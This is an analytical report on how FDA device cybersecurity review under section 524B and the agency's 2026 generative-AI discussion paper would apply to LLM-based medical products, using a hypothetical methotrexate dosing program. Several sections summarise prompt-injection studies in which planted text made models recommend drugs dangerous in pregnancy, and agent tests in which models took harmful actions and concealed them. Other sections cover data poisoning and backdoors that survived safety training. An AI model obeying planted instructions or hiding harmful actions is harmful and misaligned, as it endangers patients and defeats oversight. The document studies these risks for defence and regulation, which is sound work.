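|---|---|---|
| Development | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A secure product development framework, including a model of likely threats |
| Testing | No particular test | Several kinds, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break in |
| Components | A software bill of materials | A machine-readable version that also shows how long suppliers will support each component |
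| Flaws found after sale | A plan, disclosure procedures and patches | More detail on how to monitor, rank and communicate them |

Companies often treat the recommendations in the last column as compulsory. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) acknowledges that they are non-binding but still advises companies to check their practices against them. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity updates*, from a firm that sells security services to device makers, separates requirements from recommendations more carefully, listing the bill of materials as required and the development framework as encouraged.

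The monitor's maker could skip penetration testing and offer other evidence that the monitor resists intruders. It would then have to convince a reviewer who expects a penetration test, and few companies would risk the delay. The difference matters more if a company refuses to run a recommended test, because the FDA would then have to justify withholding clearance under the statute and could not rely on the guidance alone.

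### How broadly the FDA reads "cyber device"

The main legal argument over section 524B is about the phrase "ability to connect to the internet." The FDA's guidance counts a device as internet-capable if it could connect by any means, intentionally or not, and its examples include Bluetooth and USB ports. A monitor with no wireless connection, but with a USB port that technicians use to install software, would therefore be a cyber device even if its maker never meant it to go online.

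Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* calls this definition of a cyber device "expansive". The title of McCarty (2025), *FDA retains non-statutory definition of cyber device in final guidance*, goes further and implies that the definition is the FDA's own rather than the one Congress wrote.

The critics have a fair textual point. If any usable port satisfies the second part of the definition, that part excludes hardly any modern electronic device, and Congress presumably included it for a reason. On the other hand, Congress wrote "ability" and not "intended", and the FDA's reading makes good sense for security because a technician's infected laptop can carry an attack to a monitor that has never been online. Still, a court no longer has to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute, so a company that challenged the FDA's reading might win.

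The dispute matters little for AI products. The arthritis program, for example, sends patient details to a foundation model on a third party's servers, so it counts as able to connect to the internet under any interpretation.

### The Contec monitor

On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor made in China and also sold under the Epsimed brand. Its software contained a fixed internet address. Once connected, the monitor sent patient data to that address, which CISA found belonged to a university. The monitor could also download files from there and overwrite its own software with them without checking what they were.

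The FDA told hospitals to stop using the monitor if they needed remote monitoring, and otherwise to unplug its network cable and switch off its wireless connection. At the time, the agency knew of no injuries or attacks linked to the flaw.

CISA called the connection a backdoor. Researchers at Claroty, which specialises in securing hospital and industrial equipment, disagreed. They concluded that careless design was a more likely explanation than espionage, because the product's manuals list the same address as the one hospitals should assign to their own central monitoring computer. Claroty's account of the motive is persuasive, but the danger is much the same either way. Whoever controls that address on the wider internet could receive data from a badly configured monitor or change how it works.

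The FDA had cleared the monitor before section 524B applied, so the case shows what the older review could let through but does not show that the current one fails. Under the current review, a bill of materials probably would not have exposed the connection, because it lists components and the connection came from an instruction in the monitor's own software. A penetration test might well have exposed it if the testers had recorded where the monitor sent its data.

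But the maker commissions that test and writes the report. FDA reviewers mostly examine documents and do not normally attack the device themselves. Their independent review is less useful when they see only the maker's evidence, because a maker that didn't know about a connection like the one in the Contec monitor, or wanted to hide it, could still submit a file that showed no problem. CISA confirmed the Contec flaw by examining the monitor's software directly, after an outside researcher had reported it.

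There is little public evidence of how often the review catches serious flaws. The FDA does not generally publish the questions it sends makers or the design fixes they make in response, so outsiders see little except the clearances. The burden on makers is hard to measure for the same reason. UpDoc's 85-day review suggests that security review need not delay a simple product for long, but that is only one app. Innolitics counted a similar number of AI authorisations in the second quarter of 2025 (91) and a year later (86), but both quarters came after section 524B took effect, so the figures cannot show what it changed.

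### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has grown from 1,451 to 1,614 in a year, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In September 2026 an HHS spokesperson said no authorised device used generative AI. But three months earlier, UpDoc's maker had announced that its app was the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes that description to the company.

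The FDA's public documents on UpDoc give little support to either statement. The clearance letter, the maker's summary, the decision summary and the database entry do not mention a language model, generative AI or artificial intelligence. They describe a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, that patients can use to report readings by voice or chat and to receive their instructions. A separate part of the app calculates the dose from the doctor's plan.

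Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reconciles the two accounts by describing a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reaches a similar view from the developer's patents. One patent describes a language model that follows set agendas and extracts particular facts from what the patient says, while the patent's dosing examples rely on a clinical algorithm. Innolitics notes that this view assumes the announcement refers to the app cleared in December. That seems likely, since the announcement and the FDA's documents describe much the same kind of product.

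The FDA therefore seems to have cleared a dose calculator whose front end, according to its maker, is a language model. There is no public evidence that the agency authorised the model to make a medical decision or evaluated it as generative AI. The confidential submission may contain more detail.

The way the FDA compiles its list may explain part of the discrepancy. The FDA says it finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and UpDoc's summary has none. The agency has promised to explore ways of tagging devices that contain foundation models. HHS may also have meant only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function, but the spokesperson's statement, as MedTech Dive reported it, did not define the term.

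UpDoc's security record has a similar limit. The maker tested the app's cybersecurity under the FDA's guidance, and the agency found the software documentation acceptable, but neither public summary describes an attack on the conversation itself. The fixed dosing rules protect patients if the model invents a dose, and by default they limit each adjustment to 20%. They help less if the conversation software records a glucose reading of 250 when the patient said 150, because the calculator will then apply the rules to the wrong number. The patient can also receive the finished instruction through the same conversation, so a security reviewer would want to know whether the model could alter it on the way.

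Other generative products are on their way to review. In March 2026 the FDA gave *breakthrough designation* to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. MedTech Dive lists others, including tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that draft reports on chest X-rays. The designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers and faster handling, but does not authorise sale of the product.

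### TEMPO: patients first, submission later

Some generative AI devices have reached patients without authorisation but with the FDA's agreement. On 5 December 2025 the agency announced a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, the pilot allows unauthorised digital devices to be used in care funded through ACCESS, a new scheme under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

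Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker asks the agency not to enforce certain requirements, which can include premarket authorisation and the usual rules on informed consent and ethics boards for research. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for a listed condition, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic musculoskeletal pain or depression, and must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American makers in each of four clinical areas. These makers collect data on how patients fare, and the agency expects them to use it in a proper submission later.

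One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics identifies the product as Unpacked and describes it as generative AI that is on the US market without FDA authorisation. The pilot asks only for data that support "a reasonable expectation" of benefit, along with evidence of adequate safety, so Innolitics goes a little far when it infers that the FDA has found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market.

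The pilot's terms are defensible because the pilot is small, a clinician supervises treatment, and the FDA may learn more about a therapy chatbot from real patients than from another laboratory benchmark. A company like Limbic also has to accept that its product is a device, a classification that many developers of generative AI try hard to avoid.

This bargain works less well for security. The duties in section 524B begin when a maker files a submission, which a TEMPO maker does only after patients have used the product. The FDA's list of suggested information for applicants covers safety data, quality systems, outcome measures and interim reports, but does not mention cybersecurity. An applicant could address security in the plan for reducing risks to patients, which the list also suggests, and the FDA can ask about security before agreeing to anything. Still, outcome data are a poor substitute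 for a security check, because a product can help every patient in the pilot while containing a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

The arthritis program is a doubtful candidate for TEMPO. The pilot covers chronic musculoskeletal pain, but a mistake with methotrexate can kill, so the program probably does not meet the condition about serious risk.

### FDA review on the four tests

If the arthritis program's maker has to file a submission, the program goes through a review very close to security vetting. Section 524B requires the security work, and the FDA evaluates it before any clinic can buy the program and can refuse clearance.

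The result on the third test needs a qualification because the FDA relies on testing that the maker arranged. The timing test also becomes harder to meet as the product changes. The maker should file another submission if a new foundation model could significantly affect the program's safety, but the maker is the first to decide whether it could, and may not know when its supplier has altered the model.

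The other three cases do much worse.

| Case | Does FDA security review happen before release? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No. The FDA does not treat it as a device |
| Consumer assistant | No. It is arguably a device, but the FDA has not required a submission |
| Hospital assistant | Not for functions that Congress excluded or the FDA tolerates; yes for others, if the FDA enforces the rules |
| Built-on device | Yes, unless it is exempt, tolerated or in TEMPO |

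A small company that builds the arthritis program on a developer's model therefore has to answer the FDA's security questions, but the developer currently doesn't have to answer any if it connects the same model to the same patient's chart and offers it as a general assistant.

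## How a language model would fare in a device cybersecurity review

Suppose the maker of the arthritis program files for FDA clearance. To get a dose, the program sends the foundation model the patient's age, kidney function, blood counts and recent clinic letters. Section 524B requires the maker to submit a list of software components, a patching routine, a plan for handling flaws found after sale, and processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

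The maker can document the program's login screen, database and encrypted connection much as the maker of a bedside monitor would, but the model is harder to document.

### The file for the built-on device

The software bill of materials can list the program's own libraries by version. The model runs on its developer's servers, so the maker could argue that it is an outside service and leave it off. Espinosa's *FDA AI Medical Device Guidance*, a guide from the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, advises makers to include third-party models on the list and in their supplier records. This is sensible, because the model produces the dose. But the entry would give a reviewer little beyond the developer's name and the model's version. It would not show what data the model was trained on, which even the developer may not fully know. According to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative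 AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the datasets are often so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them.

Patching is a bigger problem. Suppose testers find that a sentence planted in a clinic letter sometimes makes the model turn a weekly dose into a daily one. In ordinary software, a programmer would rewrite the faulty lines and confirm that a previously failing test now passes. The model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers fixed during training. The model's developer can retrain it, but this may change other answers too, and the program's maker cannot retrain it. The maker can reword the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or stop sending it letters. Only withholding the letters reliably prevents the attack. The other measures make the failure rarer, so the maker could report only a lower failure rate to a reviewer who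 expects a fix.

The plan for flaws found after sale depends on the maker hearing about them. If the developer's own testers discover the problem with clinic letters, section 524B does not require the developer to tell anyone, because its duties fall on whoever files the submission. A business associate agreement requires the developer to report security incidents, but a weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as one. The maker therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to report flaws, and a small company may struggle to get one. If the maker finds the flaw first and publishes it, every other product built on the same model is exposed, possibly before anyone has a fix.

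The required processes must cover the device and its related systems, which arguably include the model developer's servers. The device maker cannot inspect those servers. The developer could describe them to the FDA confidentially in a device master file, but it does not have to.

Finally, the developer may change the model without notice. The maker can ask for a fixed version, if the developer offers one, and can run the same test cases every day to detect changes in the answers. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as other things that can change, and the maker controls at least some of these.

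An unannounced model change makes the tests of how the model responds to hostile text unreliable, and those tests matter most for this product. The parts of the file that cover the login, the encryption, the list of software libraries and any fixed limit on doses remain valid.

### The same file for the consumer assistant

If the FDA required a submission for ChatGPT's health feature, OpenAI would be both the device maker and the model's developer, so it would avoid several of the small company's difficulties.

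| Part of the file | Built-on device | Consumer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Names a model the maker cannot inspect | Names OpenAI's own model, plus other companies' services |
| Patches | The maker can filter or withhold data, but cannot retrain | OpenAI can do all three |
| Flaws found after sale | The maker may depend on the developer for news | OpenAI's own testers report to the company that must act |
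| Model changes | The maker may not know | OpenAI knows, and must decide which ones need review |

OpenAI can fix a fault on its own servers for all users at once, whereas a monitor's maker may have to wait for hospitals to install an update.

The file would be much larger, though. A reviewer of the arthritis program can ask what happens if a clinic letter contains hostile text. A reviewer of the consumer assistant would have to ask the same about uploaded files, web pages, messages in connected services and records from thousands of providers. The reviewer would also have to decide which answers to test, because the assistant may discuss any drug and topics unrelated to health, while the arthritis program returns only one kind of dose.

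OpenAI does not currently have to prepare any of this. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a security flaw in ChatGPT, and section 524B did not govern how OpenAI handled it.

### How often planted instructions work

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct medical evidence on prompt injection in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*). They wrote 12 patient scenarios and tried them on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model went through each scenario three times with planted instructions and three times without, for 216 conversations in all.

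The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the planted instructions, and in 4 of 108 without them. In one scenario, the unsafe recommendation was methotrexate with ginseng for a pregnant patient. No doctor should give methotrexate to a pregnant patient. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the models kept giving the unsafe advice after the simulated patient asked about safety. Judging by the paper's list of scenarios, its breakdown by severity appears to have two categories swapped, but the attack's success rate is above 90% in both.

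The next test used the leading models of the time and a single scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack.

These figures do not measure how often a hostile letter would fool ChatGPT. In both experiments the planted text altered the user's own message on its way to the model, so the attacker must already have compromised something on the user's side, such as a browser extension. Someone writing a referral letter has less control. The simulation also had no clinician checking the advice, and the test of leading models covered one drug and 15 attacked runs. That test does show that a model's medical and safety training were not enough to stop it from recommending one of the drugs best known to be dangerous in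 pregnancy.

Later tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with other software, are closer to the case of the letter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

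Even the lowest rate is a concern if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers may block them. The competitors could also see the whole conversation, which someone writing a letter normally cannot, and the tasks were not medical. The large gap between the best and worst models is more encouraging, because a reviewer could learn something by comparing them. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

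*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark that tests general agents on 40 kinds of task, reported a higher figure. An AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs without defenses as successful, and an automated check counted 15.4%. On one technical writing task, the rate was 51.6%. The average is a poor guide to the best current products because the models tested include some old and small ones, such as GPT-4o-mini. The spread between tasks matters more for a device review, because a model that resists attack in one task may not resist it in another.

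*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included medical tasks, and among the models it tested was GPT-5.2, which powered OpenAI's healthcare products in January. Newer generations of models completed more clinical work, but their security was largely unchanged. In medical tasks, hostile instructions generally worked better when given to the agent directly than when planted in its surroundings. A tester who only plants text in records could therefore miss the more effective attack, which could come from, for example, a malicious user on a shared hospital system.

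None of these rates measures injuries. Most benchmarks count an attack that changes the format of an answer the same way as one that changes a dose. *MPIB* (2026), a medical benchmark with 9,697 cases, adds a separate measure of severe clinical harm. The FDA would need a similar measure, because its reviewers have to decide which failures are serious enough to keep a product off the market.

### Poisoned training data, leaks and inconsistent answers

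*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone adds false or malicious material to the data a model learns from. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They added medical misinformation to a training set at a rate of one token (a word or part of a word) in every 100,000. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

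The 4.8% increase is modest, but the unchanged scores are a bigger problem for a device review, because a maker could run the usual tests and honestly report good results. An attacker may also need few poisoned samples. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 of them, regardless of the size of the dataset, were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Further training may not remove it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the main kinds of safety training.

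The arthritis program's maker cannot check the training data for bad documents because it never sees that data. OpenAI could check its own data, but it would be looking for a few hundred documents in an enormous collection.

Records can also leak through services connected to the assistant. An attacker who controls the assistant doesn't have to get past a login or steal a password, because the assistant already has permission to read the chart and perhaps to send messages. The log may show only authorised actions by an authorised program. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which text planted on web pages made an agent reveal users' earlier conversations with it. They recommend keeping each user's session memory separate, which would protect other patients but not the one whose assistant reads the page.

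Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, Claude 3 Haiku resisted some runs of an attack and gave in to others in the same scenario. Passing a single test is therefore almost no evidence that a model will resist an attack reliably. Even if it resists five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure for each attack on each version of the model. Software can run that many tests cheaply, so reviewers should deal with the variation by requiring more runs.

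### What the FDA's draft guidance covers

In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what makers of AI devices should submit. Its cybersecurity section gives seven examples of AI risks that attackers could cause or worsen:

- data poisoning
- stealing a model or inferring details from it
- evasion, in which altered inputs deceive a model into a wrong classification
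- data leakage
- overfitting, in which a model copes badly with data unlike what it learned from
- bias
- performance drift, a gradual loss of accuracy

The draft's list of threats includes poisoning and leakage. It describes leakage as access to data in the model, and does not discuss an assistant that sends a medical chart to someone through a connected service. The list omits prompt injection. The nearest entry is evasion, which fits an image classifier that labels a tumour as healthy tissue better than a chatbot that follows instructions in a letter. The draft treats variation between runs as a performance issue and says makers should evaluate repeatability where feasible, but does not connect this variation to security testing.

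The security tests the draft recommends include *fuzz testing* and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. It would do little here, because a planted sentence can be good English. Penetration testing could cover prompt injection if the testers thought to try it. For evasion, the draft suggests checking that inputs conform to expected patterns. This works for a kidney test result, which should be a number within a range, but a clinic letter has no such pattern.

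A reviewer can still ask about prompt injection despite these omissions. The seven risks are only examples, and section 524B covers vulnerabilities of any kind. Espinosa's guide lists prompt injection among the threats makers should assess. But a maker that leaves it out of its assessment can point out that the FDA's most detailed text on AI security doesn't mention it.

The guidance was also still a draft when Espinosa reviewed the matter on 22 October 2026. The FDA had marked it as not for implementation and asked for comments by 7 April 2025. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the agency put the final version on its B-list of guidances that it will publish if resources permit. It had published only one B-list guidance the year before, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its device drafts within three years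 of the end of comments (here, by April 2028). It has generally met that target, but "acting" can also mean withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comment.

### Can a one-time check work?

The law requires only reasonable assurance of security, so a language model would not have to resist every attack to pass a one-time security check. All 13 models in the competition failed that stricter standard, but few hospital monitors could meet it either.

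The stronger argument is that a product may switch to a new model during a review or soon after it. Lee and colleagues published their results for GPT-5 on 19 December 2025, and within three weeks OpenAI's healthcare products ran on GPT-5.2. A formal review that took 85 days, as UpDoc's did, could also finish after the model had changed. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that, because conditions change after sale, "it may not be possible to completely control risks" through testing beforehand. In its August discussion paper, quoted by RAPS, the agency adds that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its traditional sample testing to be practical.

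The draft's partial solution is a plan to monitor the device after sale. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k), but it can make monitoring a condition for a new type of device that goes through De Novo review. The arthritis program's route to market could therefore determine whether anyone has to monitor the model's behavior after clearance.

The other conclusion is that reviewers should check the whole product and assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. Goh and colleagues propose four layers of protection: control who can use the system, screen the model's input, restrict what its output can do, and require a person to approve important actions. Their paper does not test the layers together, but much of what they describe is ordinary software that reviewers already know how to examine.

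*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) shows what such a design can do. Its researchers attacked a healthcare AI system by three routes, with 20 scenarios for each, before and after a security redesign. The redesign kept anything supplied by the user's own device out of the model's instructions, which closed one route completely and left nothing to test there. A reviewer can verify a change like that from the design, and it holds whichever model the system uses. The other two routes, through text in patient records and through stored X-ray records that the system looked up, still needed testing. The researchers ran each scenario only once per model and version, which is little evidence for systems whose answers vary.

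The arthritis program could do well on this kind of check. The maker can stop sending the model clinic letters and send it only test results and the current prescription. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any methotrexate dose that is not weekly or that exceeds a set maximum. A reviewer can test those lines thoroughly, and they will still work if the developer replaces the model. A log can record the model's inputs and outputs, and the doctor approves each dose.

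This protection is limited, because a dose below the maximum may still be twice what a patient with weak kidneys should take, and a hurried doctor may approve it. The maker can add a rule for kidney function, then others for age and blood counts. With enough rules, the program starts to look like UpDoc's fixed calculator, and the language model may no longer add enough to justify what the maker pays its developer.

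The consumer assistant cannot use most of these measures. It has to read people's letters, because people connect their records partly to have those letters explained. No doctor approves its answers, and OpenAI cannot write a separate dosing rule for every drug and every patient. A broader filter might help, such as the one Alber and colleagues built, which compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. In their tests it caught 91.9% of harmful answers, but roughly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. In normal use, where harmful answers are presumably much rarer, false alarms would make up a far larger share of the flagged answers.

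A whole-product check would still help prevent leaks. An examiner could test whether the assistant can send anything from a patient's chart to another service without her approval. ChatGPT's current default allows "low-risk actions", so the examiner would need to know whether fixed code or the model classifies actions as low-risk. If the model does, planted text might cause it to misclassify a risky action.

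A false answer about methotrexate is harder to prevent, because the assistant needs no special permission to give it. An examiner could measure how often planted text changes such answers, set a maximum rate, and measure again whenever OpenAI changes the model.

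## The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI devices

To measure how often planted text changes an assistant's medical answers, an examiner would need a test method, a passing score and a rule for when to test again. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI that is relevant to all three. The centre suggests methods but sets no passing scores, and it asks the public how much of the checking could wait until a product is on sale.

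### What kind of document it is

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874, and took comments until 19 October. The 30-page paper contains 26 numbered questions. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy changes, does not tell makers what evidence to submit, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that one news roundup mistakenly called the paper draft guidance on the day it appeared.

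Guidance may be a long way off. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants the paper to "inform the development of future guidance", but Covington thinks formal policy could take several months to years. It cites as precedent the FDA's work on AI devices in general, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. The main guidances followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one product at a time, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. If something similar happens here, the first few generative devices to get through review may matter more than any guidance.

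### The risk grid

The paper ranks each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels. At the first, software gives information without pushing anyone towards an action, such as a score for heart disease risk. At the second, it gives information that directs action, such as a warning to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts on its own. Harm is rated from limited to severe.

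Software that only gives advice can still rank high on this grid. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin or on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

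The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. The agency may rank functions for patients as more dangerous, because patients usually cannot check what the software tells them. It would also assess whole, realistic conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can drift into directing treatment, as when a patient asks on Monday what methotrexate does and by Thursday is asking whether to take it. It would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure.

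Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the grid to ISO 14971, a risk management standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. On this reading, independence stands in for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone when people oversee the software less. This works well enough for accidents, but the probability of harm from an attack depends much more on who can put text in front of the model and what they would gain by it. A tool that only summarises referral letters for a clinic gives non-directive information, so it ranks lowest on independence, yet it routinely reads text from strangers. The harm scale, which rates the harm from relying on an incorrect output, also misses cases where planted text makes an assistant email a patient's chart to someone. The grid measures clinical risk, so a security reviewer would need to add a measure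 of exposure to attackers.

Covington notes that the paper also does not specify how much evidence the FDA would expect for products in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to the existing device classes I, II and III.

### The four cases on the grid

The table below extends the FDA's examples to the four cases, setting aside for the moment whether each one is a device.

| Case | How independently it acts | How bad a wrong output could be |
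|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Gives information, and sometimes directs action | Limited to severe, depending on the question |
| Consumer assistant | The same, but directs action more readily once it can read the chart | Severe for a drug like methotrexate, with no doctor to check the answer |
| Hospital assistant | Ranges from summarising charts to acting in other software | Limited for a summary of old visits, severe for a treatment recommendation |
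| Built-on device | Directs action, by giving the doctor one dose | Severe, although the doctor must approve the dose |

The consumer assistant ranks at least as high as the arthritis program because no clinician checks its advice on tablets before the patient follows it. Under current practice, though, probably only the arthritis program would need FDA review.

A practical difficulty is that a customer's settings can move a product up the grid after the FDA has reviewed it. The hospital assistant acts under supervision if the hospital requires a person to approve what its computer-use agents do, and on its own if the hospital drops that requirement. Some of the agents' work, such as requesting an insurer's authorisation, may be administrative and so outside the device definition. The paper includes a question about whether agents that do count as devices need extra evaluation and oversight,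 but it does not propose separate rules for them.

### An exam modelled on medical training

In its paper, the FDA writes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative device, as quoted by Digital Health Insights. The agency therefore considers assessing these devices roughly the way doctors are assessed. The first stage would be benchmarking, which Crowell compares to board exams, and the second would be clinical confirmation, which Crowell compares to supervised practice. Further checks would follow once the device was in use.

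Benchmarking means running large numbers of test cases through the device outside the clinic. The FDA would want makers to test the product as patients or doctors will use it, with its instructions, filters and connections in place. The paper lists ten elements, and testers would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
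| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sends people for care when they need it, and not when they don't |
| Safety | Keeping within scope | Resists manipulation and drift, without refusing too much |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | Avoids false confidence and defers to clinicians where it should |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and catches drug interactions |
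| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and spots implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suits the reader and does not coerce or encourage blind trust |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Gives consistent answers across repeated runs and rewordings |
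| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Works for people of different backgrounds, dialects and reading levels |
| Agents | Acting safely | Plans within limits, notices tool errors, and stops for a person before irreversible steps |

Testing of the arthritis program would naturally start with the element on numbers. A tester could lower a patient's kidney function step by step and check whether the recommended methotrexate dose falls with it, or enter a body weight of 700 kilograms and check whether the program flags the error.

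According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), makers would set the scope, methods, scoring rules and acceptance criteria, and choose the expert graders, in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. This would improve on the current cybersecurity review, in which makers run the penetration tests, but the graders still wouldn't be fully independent because the maker would choose them and presumably pay them.

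The grader could itself be a language model, if it met the same standard of independence. That would make it affordable to run a test hundreds of times, which is necessary to measure a low failure rate. But the model would have to read the text planted in the attack, which may influence it as well, so human graders would need to check a sample of its verdicts, particularly the passes.

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the paper describes five ways to confirm them, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

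1. The maker runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. The device runs in a working clinic, but staff don't see its outputs (*shadow deployment*).
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The arthritis program suits shadow deployment well. It could recommend a dose for every patient at a clinic for some months while the rheumatologists prescribed as usual, and the maker could then examine each case where the doses differed. Actors would be more useful for the consumer assistant, because its mistakes may depend on how users describe their symptoms. Not every device would need a prospective study.

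When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It has not decided how many cases such a comparison needs and asks for suggestions.

Lenz finds the confirmation methods reasonable but says the two stages amount to verification and validation, which device makers already do under those names. Her more serious criticism is that the paper does not explain where passing scores should come from. A maker normally derives them from a written statement of what its device must do. The arthritis program's maker, for example, can write that the program must never exceed a given weekly dose. Such a statement is much harder to write for software whose answers vary and whose users may ask it anything, and Lenz argues that the FDA should have dealt with this before turning to tests.

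### How much of it is about security

The FDA includes prompt injection in the element it calls "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". Testers would try hostile prompts, planted instructions, emotional pressure and long conversations that drift away from the device's purpose. A device would also score lower for refusing reasonable requests, so a maker could not pass by having it decline to read letters. This improves on the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which does not mention prompt injection.

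Security is still a small part of the exam, sharing one of the ten elements with ordinary drift and excessive refusal. Two other elements help indirectly. Repeated runs can reveal an attack that works only some of the time, and a stop before irreversible steps limits what a hijacked agent can do. As Innolitics summarises them, none of the ten elements deals directly with poisoned training data or with a patient's chart leaking through a connected service. The paper doesn't change the law, so Section 524B would still apply, and a maker would have to cover these dangers in its cybersecurity file with little specific help from the FDA.

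The element's name may also mislead testers. An assistant that obeys the letter's instruction to describe the arthritis patient's methotrexate as daily stays within its scope, because it is still answering a question about a prescription using the patient's own records. A tester who took the name literally might check only whether planted text can make the assistant talk about something else, and would then pass a product that gives a lethal dose. The FDA could avoid this by making resistance to hostile text a separate element and requiring tests of whether such text changes in-scope answers.

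The comparison with doctors is weakest here. A doctor who knows that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly will not prescribe it daily just because a sentence in a letter tells computers to. A language model can have medical knowledge and still be tricked. Lee and colleagues found that leading models recommended thalidomide in pregnancy only when under attack. A high score for medical knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model is secure.

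Innolitics thinks the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. For clinical knowledge, this seems clearly better than a separate test for each maker. But attackers change their methods once a defence blocks them, and a fixed set of planted sentences would soon measure little more than whether developers had trained their models on it. The FDA lists this kind of contamination among the problems with public benchmarks. A shared security benchmark would need new, unpublished attacks for each round, and people with the time to invent them.

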